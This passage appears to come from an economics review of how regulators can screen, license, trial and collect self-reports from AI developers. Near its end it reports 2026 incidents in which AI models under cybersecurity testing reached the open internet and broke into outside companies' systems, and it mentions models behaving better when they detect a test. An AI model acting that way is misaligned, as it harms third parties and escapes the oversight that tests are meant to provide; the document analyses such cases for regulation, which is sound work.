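Auditors can also condemn safe developers by mistake. If the probability of this is r, a safe developer stays on track A only when 2 + 60r is at most 6, so r can't exceed about 7%. Doubling the fine to $120 million would halve the detection rate the regulator needs, but it would also halve the highest error rate at which safe developers stay on track A. Whatever the fine, the audit must be at least 23/4 times (nearly six times) as likely to condemn a risky developer as a safe one. Raising the track B fee to $20 million would cut this ratio to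 two, but the fine would have to rise to about $100 million to keep the required detection rate the same.

Even with an honest auditor, the scheme is better at sorting developers than at controlling their conduct. A developer on track A does not pay for the harm it causes, so it gains nothing by cutting its expected harm from $1 million to $500,000 unless the auditor also checks for that. Track B gives a developer a reason to reduce harm as long as it can pay for the harm it causes.

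### The EU's voluntary code

AI developers in the EU already have a similar choice. They can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing and following a code of practice, or they can show it in another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other developers have to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

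The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among its signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

These choices are weak evidence of how risky a developer is. Developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code, and those that don't sign face more questions but no extra liability. A risky developer has good reason to sign, because signing makes close scrutiny less likely. Under Fryer's scheme, by contrast, it would have to let an auditor inspect it to get the lighter rules. Signatories can also withdraw at any time. xAI's partial signature looks more like an objection to particular terms than a sign of how dangerous its models are.

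The code may be more useful for showing which companies cooperate. According to Mondaq, the companies that the AI Office asked about missing training-data summaries had also stayed out of informal talks with the office.

### Licences that only good models can afford

A regulator can also set the terms of entry so that providers with bad models stay away. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a menu of licences for this purpose, which does not require the regulator to see inside the model. Each provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which caps the price it may charge according to how its model performs on test data.

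A regulator might charge a $10 million entry fee and offer a licence that allows $30 million in revenue if the provider's model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider with a 50% chance of passing expects $15 million in revenue and enters, while one with a 30% chance expects $9 million and stays out. The regulator has to choose the fee and the licences so that every provider with a compliant model can expect to recover the fee and no provider with a non-compliant model can.

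Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, this is possible exactly when any random mixture of results from non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. A rule that requires a model to be more than 70% accurate for both men and women doesn't meet this condition. Suppose one model is 95% accurate for men and 50% for women, and another is the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each query to one of the two with equal probability is 72.5% accurate for both groups and passes without improving either model.

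A checklist usually creates this problem even if each item would be enforceable alone, because a provider can combine models that fail on different items. The regulator could treat all such combinations as non-compliant, but that would exclude some providers that meet the original rule. A menu for AI developers therefore works better with a single measure of risk than with a long list of separate thresholds, although a single measure may leave out much of what matters.

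### Whom to inspect, and whether to keep the promise

Fryer's scheme gives the regulator a reason to stop auditing. If it works, every developer on track A is safe, so the regulator expects each audit to find nothing and can save money by skipping it. Risky developers that foresee this will join track A. Wagner and Knoepfle's inspector was likewise tempted to stop inspecting a firm it trusted.

Economists call such problems costly state verification. The field began with a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend about an investor who had to pay to check an entrepreneur's reported income. Under the best contract, the investor checked only when the entrepreneur reported a low income. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) applies the idea to a regulator that sets pollution limits but cannot pay or charge the firm. Each firm knows the strictest limit under which it would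 still operate. The regulator can learn this limit by paying for an inspection, and a firm that dislikes the limit it is given can close or leave.

If the regulator can bind itself to both limits and inspections, it divides firms into up to three groups. The cleanest get a common limit and no inspections. Those in the middle face random inspections. The regulator offers the dirtiest a limit that they will refuse, because keeping them in business is not worth the cost. It never inspects a whole group with certainty, because slightly fewer inspections would save money and still deter lies.

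A firm in the middle group that has reported honestly gets a laxer limit after an inspection than it would have had without one. The regulator gives the reward after an inspection because a liar can never collect it then. *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection* (Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann, 2024) finds a similar pattern when a government buys goods and can pay the supplier. Suppose a supplier with costs of $10 million could claim they are $14 million, and the government inspects a quarter of all claims. Lying then gains the supplier $4 million three times in four, or $3 million on average. A $12 million bonus for each honest supplier that the government inspects is also worth $3 million on average, and it does not raise a liar's expected gain.

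Such promises are hard to keep. Once the regulator knows how clean a firm is, it no longer has a reason to give that firm a lax limit. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether an agency inspects at random with the promised probability. Ahmadzadeh therefore studies the case where the regulator can commit to only one of its two tools.

The US Environmental Protection Agency can commit to limits, which are written into law, but not to a rate of inspection, because Congress sets its budget each year. In the model, such a regulator does best by inspecting the whole middle group and nobody else. To make this believable, it commits in advance to a limit so strict that any firm in the group would shut down if it were not inspected. If the regulator skipped an inspection, it would then lose everything it gains from having the firm in business. A track A licence that lapsed unless the auditor had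 finished by a set date could work similarly.

The EU's carbon market had the opposite weakness in its first phase, from 2005 to 2007. Accredited auditors checked emissions, but governments gave industry so many free permits that the carbon price fell almost to zero. In the model, a regulator that can commit only to inspections never does better than one that can commit only to limits, and may do worse. It is tempted to relax the limit for uninspected firms to keep some of the dirtier ones in business. To remove that temptation, it may have to inspect firms it would rather have excluded.

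If inspecting even the dirtiest firm is worth the cost, the regulator does as well by promising only to inspect every firm that asks as it does by committing to limits. Firms that need a laxer limit then ask for an inspection, and the rest accept the common limit.

All these results assume that an inspection reveals the firm's type perfectly. Ahmadzadeh contrasts them with a 1989 model by Jeffrey Banks in which inspections sometimes fail and the inspecting side cannot commit to anything. In that model, the party seeking a budget reveals nothing about its needs. Audits of AI developers are closer to Banks's imperfect inspections, which makes the regulator's ability to commit in advance more important.

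### Developers that do not know their own risk

Screening can reveal only what a firm knows or believes. A start-up may not yet understand its own system, and a large developer may sincerely disagree with the regulator about how dangerous its model is. A developer that wrongly believes it is safe will choose the track for safe developers in good faith.

Suppose q is 40%, just above the minimum for the two-track menu, and a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of being risky. Track A costs it 2 + 0.5 × 24 = $14 million on average, and track B costs 5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = $15.5 million. It chooses A, as does every developer that puts its chance of being risky below 80%. Even if audits exposed every risky developer, those that put the chance below about 10% would still choose A.

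In Laffont's model, a regulator with strong courts pays the firm no rent on average because the firm signs the contract before it knows its costs. A government could similarly ask developers to accept terms before they train a model, while they are still unsure how dangerous it will be. But it would have to enforce those terms even on the developers that later discovered they were losing money.

The menu also affects how hard developers try to learn their type. Suppose the same developer can buy a test for $1 million that reveals its type before it chooses. It would then pay $2 million on track A if it is safe and $25 million on track B if it is risky, an average of $13.5 million before the price of the test. At a q of 40%, this is only $500,000 less than it would pay if it chose without the test, so it would not buy the test. If q rises to 60%, choosing without the test costs an average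 of $15.5 million. The test then saves $2 million, so the developer has a reason to buy it.

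## Staged release and licences that depend on test results

The regulator can require the developer to produce evidence about a product's risks before selling it widely. This evidence can reveal a risk that the developer itself has not recognised, which a menu of rules cannot do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that sincerely believes its product is safer than society thinks. The regulator has its own estimate of the risk but does not know the developer's. A limited trial can give both of them information that neither had.

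### Why payments for harm fall short

Suppose 10 million people would each pay $100 a year for an AI product. The product either does no harm to others or does $300 of harm a year for each user. The regulator thinks the chance that it is harmful is 50%, so it expects $150 of harm per user and opposes an immediate full release. The developer thinks the chance is 10% and expects $30 per user.

If the developer has to pay for any harm that occurs, it expects to keep $70 of every $100 and releases the product to all 10 million people at once. A developer that shared the regulator's beliefs would expect to lose $50 per user, so it would start with a trial of the size that is best for society.

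The regulator and the developer may still disagree after a trial. Suppose the trial raises an alarm 80% of the time if the product is harmful and 20% of the time if it is harmless. After an alarm, the regulator puts the chance that the product is harmful at 80% and expects $240 of harm per user. The developer puts the chance at about 31% and expects to pay $92 per user, so it keeps selling.

The regulator could instead set the tax on each sale equal to its own estimate of the harm. The tax would be $150 before the trial, $240 after an alarm and $60 after a clean result. The developer would then sell in the second year only after a clean result, as the regulator wants. But it would run too large a trial in the first year, because it is too confident that the result will be clean. A clean result makes full release worth $40 per user. The regulator puts the chance of a clean result at 50%, so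 it values a trial result at $20 per user, while the developer puts the chance at 74% and values a trial result at $29.60.

Suppose a trial with m million users produces a result with probability √(m/5), and the two years matter equally. The best trial size maximises

10v × √(m/5) − 50m,

where v is the value of a result per user and 50 is the loss in dollars on each trial user. The regulator's v gives a trial of 800,000 people and the developer's gives 1.75 million. By the regulator's estimate, the larger trial reduces the net benefit to society from $40 million to about $31 million.

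A regulator that knew the developer's beliefs could correct for this with an extra charge for optimism. In the example, the charge would be $38.4 million for a trial of 800,000 users, but the developer could avoid it by pretending to be as worried as the regulator. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also prove that trials are generally too large if the tax cannot exceed sales revenue, even when the developer and regulator agree about the risk. With that limit, the developer in the example would pay $100 per trial user instead of $150, so it would lose nothing by adding more users.

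### A limit on users, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users directly. The regulator either allows full release or sets a maximum trial size. After the trial, it approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it. In the example, the regulator would limit the trial to 800,000 people and allow full release only after a clean result. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to sell to at least that many people, so the regulator gets the right trial size without knowing what the developer believes.

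| Policy | Users in the first year | On sale after an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 10 million | Yes |
| Payment for actual harm | 10 million | Yes |
| Tax on expected harm | 1.75 million | No |
| Trial limit, then approval or withdrawal | 800,000 | No |

A tax could achieve the same result if it took all the revenue of any developer that chose a different trial size. The taxes in the table fail because they charge a constant rate per user and let the developer choose the number of users.

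The scheme requires a release that the developer can reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access, but one that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies. If a release cannot be reversed, the regulator should allow only products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm, which would rule out the product in the example.

The trial's result also has to be public. If the developer alone saw an alarm, it could report a clean result and sell $1 billion worth of the product the next year.

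The claim that this policy is best for society depends on the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's estimate of 10% is correct, the limit delays a product whose benefits exceed its expected harm by $70 per user. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making developers pay for harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce the payments.

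Some regulators already run controlled trials, known as regulatory sandboxes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015 so that firms could test financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Authorities in the United States and Germany have similar programmes for self-driving vehicles, and the EU's AI Act provides for sandbox testing before full deployment. But a sandbox works like the two-stage policy only if the regulator can stop firms from launching without going through the sandbox first.

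AI developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its AI model Claude Mythos. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this release as an example of the trials they model. In their model, a developer left to itself chooses a larger trial than society would want.

### Licences that make bad products unprofitable

A firm may be able to profit from trials that give the wrong answer. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a drug company that knows its drug is a placebo. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion and the regulator approves 5% of useless drugs by mistake. The company expects $50 million from a trial, so it runs one. To deter it, the regulator would have to approve no more than 1% of useless drugs, but a test that strict would also reject more good ones.

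Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, solve this problem by tying the firm's revenue to the evidence. Suppose the licence lets the firm earn $200 million if its drug passes the trial and nothing if it fails. A useless drug that passes 5% of the time brings in $10 million on average, which only covers the cost of the trial. An effective drug that passes 80% of the time brings in $160 million on average.

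More generally, the regulator can allow revenue of C × E, where C is the cost of entry and E is an e-value. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 for any product that does not meet the requirement. In the example, E is 20 if the product passes the trial and 0 if it fails. The company chooses from a menu of such licences before the trial.

The regulator must be able to limit what the company earns. The company must care only about its expected profit, although *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) cites a later extension to companies with other attitudes to risk. The company must also know roughly how good its product is. An over-optimistic developer would pay the fee in good faith, so the licence would limit its revenue but would not keep it out.

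The AI licences of Singh and colleagues work in the same way. Each model has an evidence distribution P, which gives the probability of every possible test result. A menu of licences ensures what they call obedience if

E_P[π] ≤ C for every licence π and every non-compliant P,

where E_P[π] is the provider's expected revenue and C is now the entry fee. No provider with a failing model can then expect to make a profit. The menu is feasible if, for every compliant P, at least one licence gives expected revenue above C.

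Their exact theorem is that a menu can meet both conditions if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. Convexity is the previous section's requirement that mixtures of failing models also fail. It is necessary because a provider that splits its queries at random between two models expects to earn a weighted average of what each would earn alone. If neither model can recover the fee under any licence, the mixture cannot either, so no menu can admit the mixture while keeping out both models.

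A closed set includes its own boundary. A rule that a model must be at least 70% accurate breaks this condition because the boundary is on the passing side. A model at 69.999% fails but has almost the same expected revenue, under any licence, as a model at exactly 70%, which passes. Requiring more than 70% solves the problem because a model at exactly 70% then fails too.

Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that exploited a rule banning certain distributions of test results but not mixtures of them. Each test had three possible outcomes, and the regulator banned three distributions, in which the outcomes had probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% in different orders. The provider used the three banned distributions equally often, so each outcome came up a third of the time. A regulator that compared the results with each banned distribution separately granted a licence, while one that also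 banned the mixtures kept the provider out.

### The cost of closing the loophole

The non-compliant set for a checklist is usually not convex, because a provider can combine models that fail different items into a mixture that passes. The regulator can close this loophole by banning the set's convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains all the failing distributions.

Keeping out mixtures of failing models also excludes some compliant firms. Suppose again that a model must be more than 70% accurate for both men and women. One failing model might be right for every man and 70% of women, and another for 70% of men and every woman. An equal mixture of the two scores 85% for both groups. To keep out all such mixtures, the regulator has to reject every model whose two scores add up to 170 or less, including a single model that meets the requirement by scoring 84% for both.

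The regulator could instead set a threshold for the average of the two scores. An average meets the theorem's condition, but a threshold of 80% would admit a model that is right for 95% of men and 65% of women. The regulator has to choose between excluding some good models and allowing some unequal ones.

A licence can also grow in value as test results arrive. Suppose the requirement is accuracy above 70%, and a licence starts at the $10 million entry fee. Each correct answer raises its value by 9% and each wrong one cuts it by 21%. If 80 of the first 100 answers are right, the licence is worth about $88 million. With 70 right, it is worth about $3.5 million. Rare lucky runs bring the average licence value for a 70% accurate model up to $10 million, which only matches the entry fee, so its provider has nothing to gain by entering. Providers can choose larger or smaller steps, as long as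 a provider with such a model could not expect a profit.

Singh and colleagues tested a growing licence on image classifiers that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. The entry fee was 15 and the maximum revenue was 250. A model trained to handle unusual backgrounds as well earned the maximum, while a conventionally trained one never recovered the fee. The test was a favourable one, because the regulator had built its banned set from the conventional model.

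Another experiment showed how an imprecise measure can exclude compliant providers. The rule required the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to be less than 60 percentage points. Providers with a gap of 50 points complied but did not participate, because the statistic used in the licence overstated the gap. Providers participated only when their gap was about 45 points or less.

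### Rewarding more than the minimum

A minimum safety score gives firms no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a contest. Developers submit their models, and the regulator rejects those below the minimum. It then pairs the rest at random and rewards the developer of the safer model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers do not get back what they spent on safety.

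Suppose developers value the reward at anything from zero to $20 million, with every value equally likely. In equilibrium, a developer that values it at v million dollars spends v²/40 million dollars more than the minimum. One that values it at $10 million spends an extra $2.5 million, and one that values it at $20 million spends an extra $10 million.

Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises participation by up to 15% and compliance by 20% compared with a simple pass mark. These figures come from simulations with assumed values for the firms. The proof also assumes that the regulator can score safety on a single scale and that spending more always produces a safer model. If developers can spend money to raise their scores without making their models safer, the auction rewards that spending.

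### What a test can miss

All these licences work only if the provider cannot choose which results the regulator sees. The earlier licence had a $10 million fee and allowed $30 million in revenue after a pass, so a provider with a 30% chance of passing stayed out. If that provider can run the test three times and submit the best result, its chance of passing rises to 66% and its expected revenue to almost $20 million, so it enters. Charging the fee for every attempt would deter it again, but someone would have to count the attempts. An outside tester could do this if it had no reason to favour the provider.

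The firm also has to deploy the same model that passed the test. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) see an advantage in checking an algorithm after training but before deployment. A lender's algorithm, unlike a loan officer's judgement, exists in full before the first loan, so a regulator can examine it before it does any harm. If the regulator waited to see how many borrowers defaulted, it might punish the lender for bad luck. But an early check can cost more than counting bad loans, and it is less informative if the real applicants differ from those in the training data.

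An AI model can behave differently in ordinary use than it did in testing, either because the developer updated it after the test or because it behaves better when it detects a test. A licence that expands as good results accumulate could help if the regulator kept adding results from ordinary use. The regulator would have to collect those results without revealing to the provider or the model which queries counted.

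Trials are less likely to detect rare harms. Suppose the product with 10 million potential users causes, on average, one $1 billion disaster a year for every 5 million users. At full scale, that means two disasters a year, or $200 of harm per user, which is twice what the product is worth. A year-long trial with 800,000 users has only about a 15% chance of including a disaster, so a product that should not go on sale would usually pass. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, can reveal such a risk without waiting for an accident, but it does not show how often accidents will happen.

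Some harms appear only once a product is widely used. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, point out that the painkiller OxyContin passed its clinical trials but led to a society-wide epidemic. An AI system that slightly shifts its users' political views might likewise look harmless in a small trial but affect an election after full release.

### When the regulator has to rely on what firms say

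If a trial cannot measure a risk, the regulator may have to ask the firms about it. Callander and Li study this situation for innovations that are hard to reverse and whose consequences firms know but cannot prove. They find that competition can make the firms' advice less useful.

In the model, an incumbent already earns money from the existing product, and entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation. One firm will win the whole new market. An entrant recommends approval whenever it would win, even if the innovation is harmful, so the regulator learns nothing about safety from its advice. The incumbent has profits to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win with a better product than the existing one. The regulator can trust that recommendation, but the incumbent does not recommend good innovations that would benefit a rival.

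Suppose each firm's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator forbids new products unless the incumbent recommends them. With n equally capable firms, the chance of approval is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

| Number of firms | Chance that at least one new product is better | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

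With enough competitors, a regulator that is less worried about harm starts to favour approval, because it expects the winning product to be good. It then makes the opposite mistake of approving the innovation if any firm recommends it, so an entrant can get a harmful product onto the market over the incumbent's objections.

These results depend on firms staying silent when they have nothing to gain. If three or more firms all agreed to tell the truth, the regulator could spot a single liar and learn everything. Callander and Li consider such an agreement unrealistic because firms with no stake in the decision would have to lobby for the winner.

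Callander and Li cite FM radio as a case where an incumbent's advice delayed a good technology. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated AM radio, told the US communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM networks and with television. The regulator restricted FM, and the public went without it for more than a decade. They find that delaying competition in the new market can make an incumbent more willing to reveal a good innovation, because it can profit before rivals arrive.

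## Self-reporting of violations and incidents

The firms in Callander and Li's model give advice about products not yet sold. Regulators also ask firms to report past violations and accidents, such as a breach of an emissions limit or a chemical spill. A firm that reports them may give the regulator evidence it would never have found, so the firm needs a reason to expect that staying silent would leave it worse off.

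### The price of a confession

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out what a regulator should charge a firm that confesses. Suppose the fine for a violation is $100,000 and the regulator catches 10% of violators. A violator that keeps quiet pays $10,000 on average. If the regulator charges $9,900 for a confession and does not inspect firms that confess, every violator saves money on average by confessing.

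In general, a violator confesses if

r ≤ p × F,

where r is the charge for confessing, and p and F are the chance of detection and the fine, as in Becker's inequality. Setting r just below p × F leaves deterrence almost unchanged. A firm that would gain $12,000 from a violation still commits it, and one that would gain $8,000 still complies.

The regulator needs fewer inspections, however. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 plants break the rule. Without self-reporting, the regulator has to inspect 100 plants to keep the detection rate at 10%. With self-reporting, the 400 violators report themselves, and the regulator inspects only 60 plants, 10% of the other 600. The violators also benefit if they dislike risk, because they pay a known $9,900 instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000.

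The charge for confessing has to fall with the chance of detection. If the regulator catches only 1% of violators, it can charge at most $1,000 for a confession, and at 0.1% it can charge at most $100. If it catches nobody, firms will confess only if confessing is free, and violations then cost them nothing. Self-reporting helps a small inspectorate achieve more, but it cannot work without some threat of discovery.

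Kaplow and Shavell also prove that when firms can report their own violations, some threat of inspection is always worth its cost. With no threat, every firm that could gain from a violation would commit one and report it without penalty, leaving almost no firms to inspect. A small chance of inspection would therefore cost very little and would deter some firms.

As in Fryer's two-track scheme, the regulator is tempted to stop inspecting, because all the guilty plants have confessed and only innocent ones are left to inspect. If inspectors mistakenly clear 30% of guilty plants and condemn 20% of innocent ones, the regulator has to cut the charge for confessing to $7,000, and only innocent plants pay the full fine.

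Processing a confession also costs money. If an inspection costs $5,000 and the regulator would have inspected one violator in ten, each confession saves it $500 on average. But the regulator now has to collect payment from every violator instead of a tenth of them, so the scheme saves money only if handling each payment costs less than about $556. The cost of handling payments helps explain why drivers do not report their own illegal turns.

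When the authorities know about the harm but not who caused it, a confession is especially valuable because it ends the search. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount for confessing should shrink as evidence accumulates. A firm that confesses when it has a 10% chance of being found out should get about 90% off the fine, while one that waits until the chance is 80% should get about 20% off.

### Why firms stay silent

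Kaplow and Shavell note that real discounts are often too small to make confession worthwhile. Firms also differ in how easily they can hide violations. A firm that knows it has a 2% chance of detection expects to lose $2,000 by keeping quiet, so it will not pay $9,900 to confess. A firm with only $20,000 in assets has the same expected loss at a 10% chance of detection.

Charging firms more for the harm they report can make their reports less honest. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2009) models firms that pay a tax on the emissions they report and a penalty on any unreported emissions that an audit reveals. A higher tax leads firms to pollute less but also to hide more. If the tax is at least the penalty times the chance of an audit, they report nothing.

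Self-reporting matters most when other people can use the report. Neighbours who know about a toxic release can stop drinking the water, and a quick clean-up can limit the damage. Evans and colleagues find that the more a report reduces harm, the lower the tax on reported emissions should be. If disclosure removes the harm entirely, the regulator should charge nothing for them and can rely on very few audits.

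Self-reporting can also reduce compliance by leading the regulator to inspect less often. In *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, Rablen and Samuel (2021) show that this happens in markets with few competitors if inspecting a large firm costs the same as inspecting a small one. The market for frontier AI looks like such a market. The regulator in their model accepts the extra harm because the savings on inspections outweigh it.

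### Using confessions to stop bribery

The inspector has been honest in the work discussed so far. *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* (Angelucci and Russo, 2017) studies a government whose officials can sell permits to firms that broke the rules or demand money from firms that followed them.

Suppose a permit is worth $10,000 to a firm, and an official who misbehaves expects a penalty of only $1,000. A firm that failed the check would pay a bribe of up to $10,000 for the permit. To stop the official from accepting it, the government has to pay the official at least $9,000 more for a refusal than for an approval. But if the difference is over $1,000, the official gains by refusing a firm that passed, or by threatening to refuse it unless it pays. No pay scale prevents both kinds of misconduct. Without reports from firms, a government that allows the activity does best to pay a flat wage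 and tolerate bribery.

Angelucci and Russo's solution adds a message from the firm:

1. The official checks the firm, and both of them see the result.
2. The firm can tell the government, by text message for example, that it did not comply.
3. If it does, the government refuses the permit and pays the official a $9,000 bonus.
4. If it does not, the official decides, and the pay is the same either way.

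Extortion fails because a firm that passed the check can refuse to pay and send no message. The official then earns the same whether or not the firm gets the permit, so refusing it would only risk a penalty. Bribery fails because a $10,000 bribe, minus the expected penalty of $1,000, is worth no more to the official than the bonus. A firm that cannot buy the permit will be denied it whether or not it confesses, so a small reward, such as a refund of the application fee, is enough to make it confess.

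The government never has to check the messages, because a firm that passed would lose money by confessing falsely. It would give up a $10,000 permit, and the official could offer it at most $8,000 in return, which is the bonus minus the expected penalty.

The scheme must let firms confess only after their meeting with the official has ended and before the official files a decision. Otherwise a firm could promise not to confess in return for a deal, or an official could commit to a refusal and push an honest firm into confessing. Officials might also recruit fake applicants to collect bonuses, so the government should assign applications at random and may need to cap them. The bonuses also cost public money. If raising $1 costs society $1.20, the scheme is better than tolerating bribery only when each wrongly issued permit does more than $10,800 of damage.

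The scheme works only if officials can see some of what firms do. Suppose the check catches 60% of firms that did not comply, and the other 40% still get their permits. A firm then complies if doing so costs less than $6,000, or 60% of the permit's value. If officials could see nothing, no firm would have a reason to comply or confess. The scheme addresses the problem of officials hiding what they know, so it would not help an honest AI regulator that knows too little.

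### Firms that would rather not know

Kaplow and Shavell assume that a firm knows what it has done, but when the rules are complicated, it may have to pay for an investigation to find out. During a review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to show why firms may avoid auditing themselves.

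Suppose a plant has an undiscovered leak that does $400,000 of harm and would cost $200,000 to repair. The regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the leak if the plant hasn't investigated, but a 40% chance if the plant has investigated and left a paper trail. A fine of $1 million gives a plant that knows about the leak the right incentive to repair it, since the expected fine of $400,000 equals the harm. But a plant that never looks expects to pay only $100,000, so it saves money by not looking, even though finding and repairing the leak would benefit society.

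Pfaff and Sanchirico would raise the fine for firms that did not investigate. With a $4 million fine, not investigating would also cost the plant $400,000 on average, and the plant would investigate as long as doing so cost less than $200,000. A regulator usually cannot see how thoroughly a firm has investigated, so they suggest relying on indirect evidence, such as how the regulator found the violation, whether the firm disclosed it and whether the firm tried to fix it.

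Under its 1995 audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives all of the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of a violation if a firm finds the violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 10 days, corrects it within 60 days and cooperates. A firm that meets the other conditions but has no systematic audit programme gets 75% off that part. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify, so firms get no discount for disclosing the violations that the public most needs to know about. Industry wanted more protection, and 21 states passed laws that limit the use of audit findings as evidence.

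### Evidence from cartels, polluters and power plants

Self-reporting is well suited to cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices. Under a leniency programme, only the first member to confess escapes punishment. Each member therefore has to worry that another will confess, as well as that the authorities will investigate, so the risk of discovery can be high even if the authorities have few investigators.

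Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied 20 years of US cartel prosecutions, including the years before and after the government expanded leniency in 1993. He estimated that the new policy cut the cartel formation rate by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so these figures depend on his model of how cartels behave. The raw data fit that model, however, because discoveries rose when the policy began and later fell below their old level.

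Evidence is less clear on whether the US audit policy causes firms to improve. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared facilities that disclosed violations with facilities that did not. The disclosing facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. But firms chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to improve. Rablen and Samuel note that Toffel and Short found that earlier research had left the link between self-reporting and reduced harm unclear.

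A routine report can also be false. Coal power plants in China run monitors in their own chimneys and send the readings to the government. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO₂ Emissions Standards in China*, compared these readings with satellite measurements before and after stricter limits took effect in July 2014. Reported sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by about 14% on average. The satellite data supported the reports where the new limits were milder, but not in the regions with the toughest limits. A satellite cannot isolate a single chimney, so the mismatch does not prove that any particular plant falsified its readings. But Evans and colleagues' model would predict this mismatch, since plants under the toughest limits had the most to gain from false reports.

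### The AI break-ins of 2026

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins by its models. The models were doing exercises built by Irregular, a testing company, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Similar cases at Meta and Google came to light over the next two months.

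| Case | Who found it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | Anthropic, by searching its test records | Anthropic announced it six days after identifying the cases |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | Anthropic, while preparing records for an outside review | Anthropic announced it in September |
| Meta, one outside service | Irregular, which told Meta | A news outlet reported it, and Meta confirmed it the same day |
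| Google, three companies | Irregular, which told Google in late July | A newspaper reported it in September, and Google confirmed it |

The Information first reported Meta's case (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google's break-ins dated from May (TechRadar, *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*). Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). A spokesperson said the company had notified authorities (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). By then Google was one of the few large developers that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

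The victims could not be relied on to detect the break-ins. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. A developer that stayed silent still ran some risk of exposure, because Irregular worked for several developers and knew about their cases. Like a cartel member, Irregular could disclose what it knew, although no leniency programme rewarded it for doing so.

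The UK government's AI Security Institute found other cases when it ran 122 cybersecurity tests on seven models. In 10 of the tests, models took unauthorised actions on the open internet, according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*. The institute counted 19 separate incidents, nearly all involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. It saw directly how the models behaved in its own tests, but those tests could not have revealed break-ins during the companies' tests.

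### What reporting cost

Most of the burden Anthropic has described came from fixing the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also built a system to block escapes as they happen. A company that discovered the same fault and kept quiet would still have had good reason to do much of this.

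Reporting itself brought Anthropic publicity and outside scrutiny. It agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks with wide access to records and staff. It also received formal requests for information from the EU AI Office. Anthropic did not mention a fine, and nobody has published an estimate of the sales or goodwill it lost.

Such costs could easily exceed the penalties for not reporting under the American state laws. New York limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, so if a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming to light, a company expects to lose at most $100,000 in fines by hiding it. A large developer could lose more than that from a single cancelled contract. The threat of fines is therefore unlikely to explain Anthropic's disclosure. Better explanations are its concern for its reputation, its own views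 about safety and the attention that OpenAI's case had already drawn.

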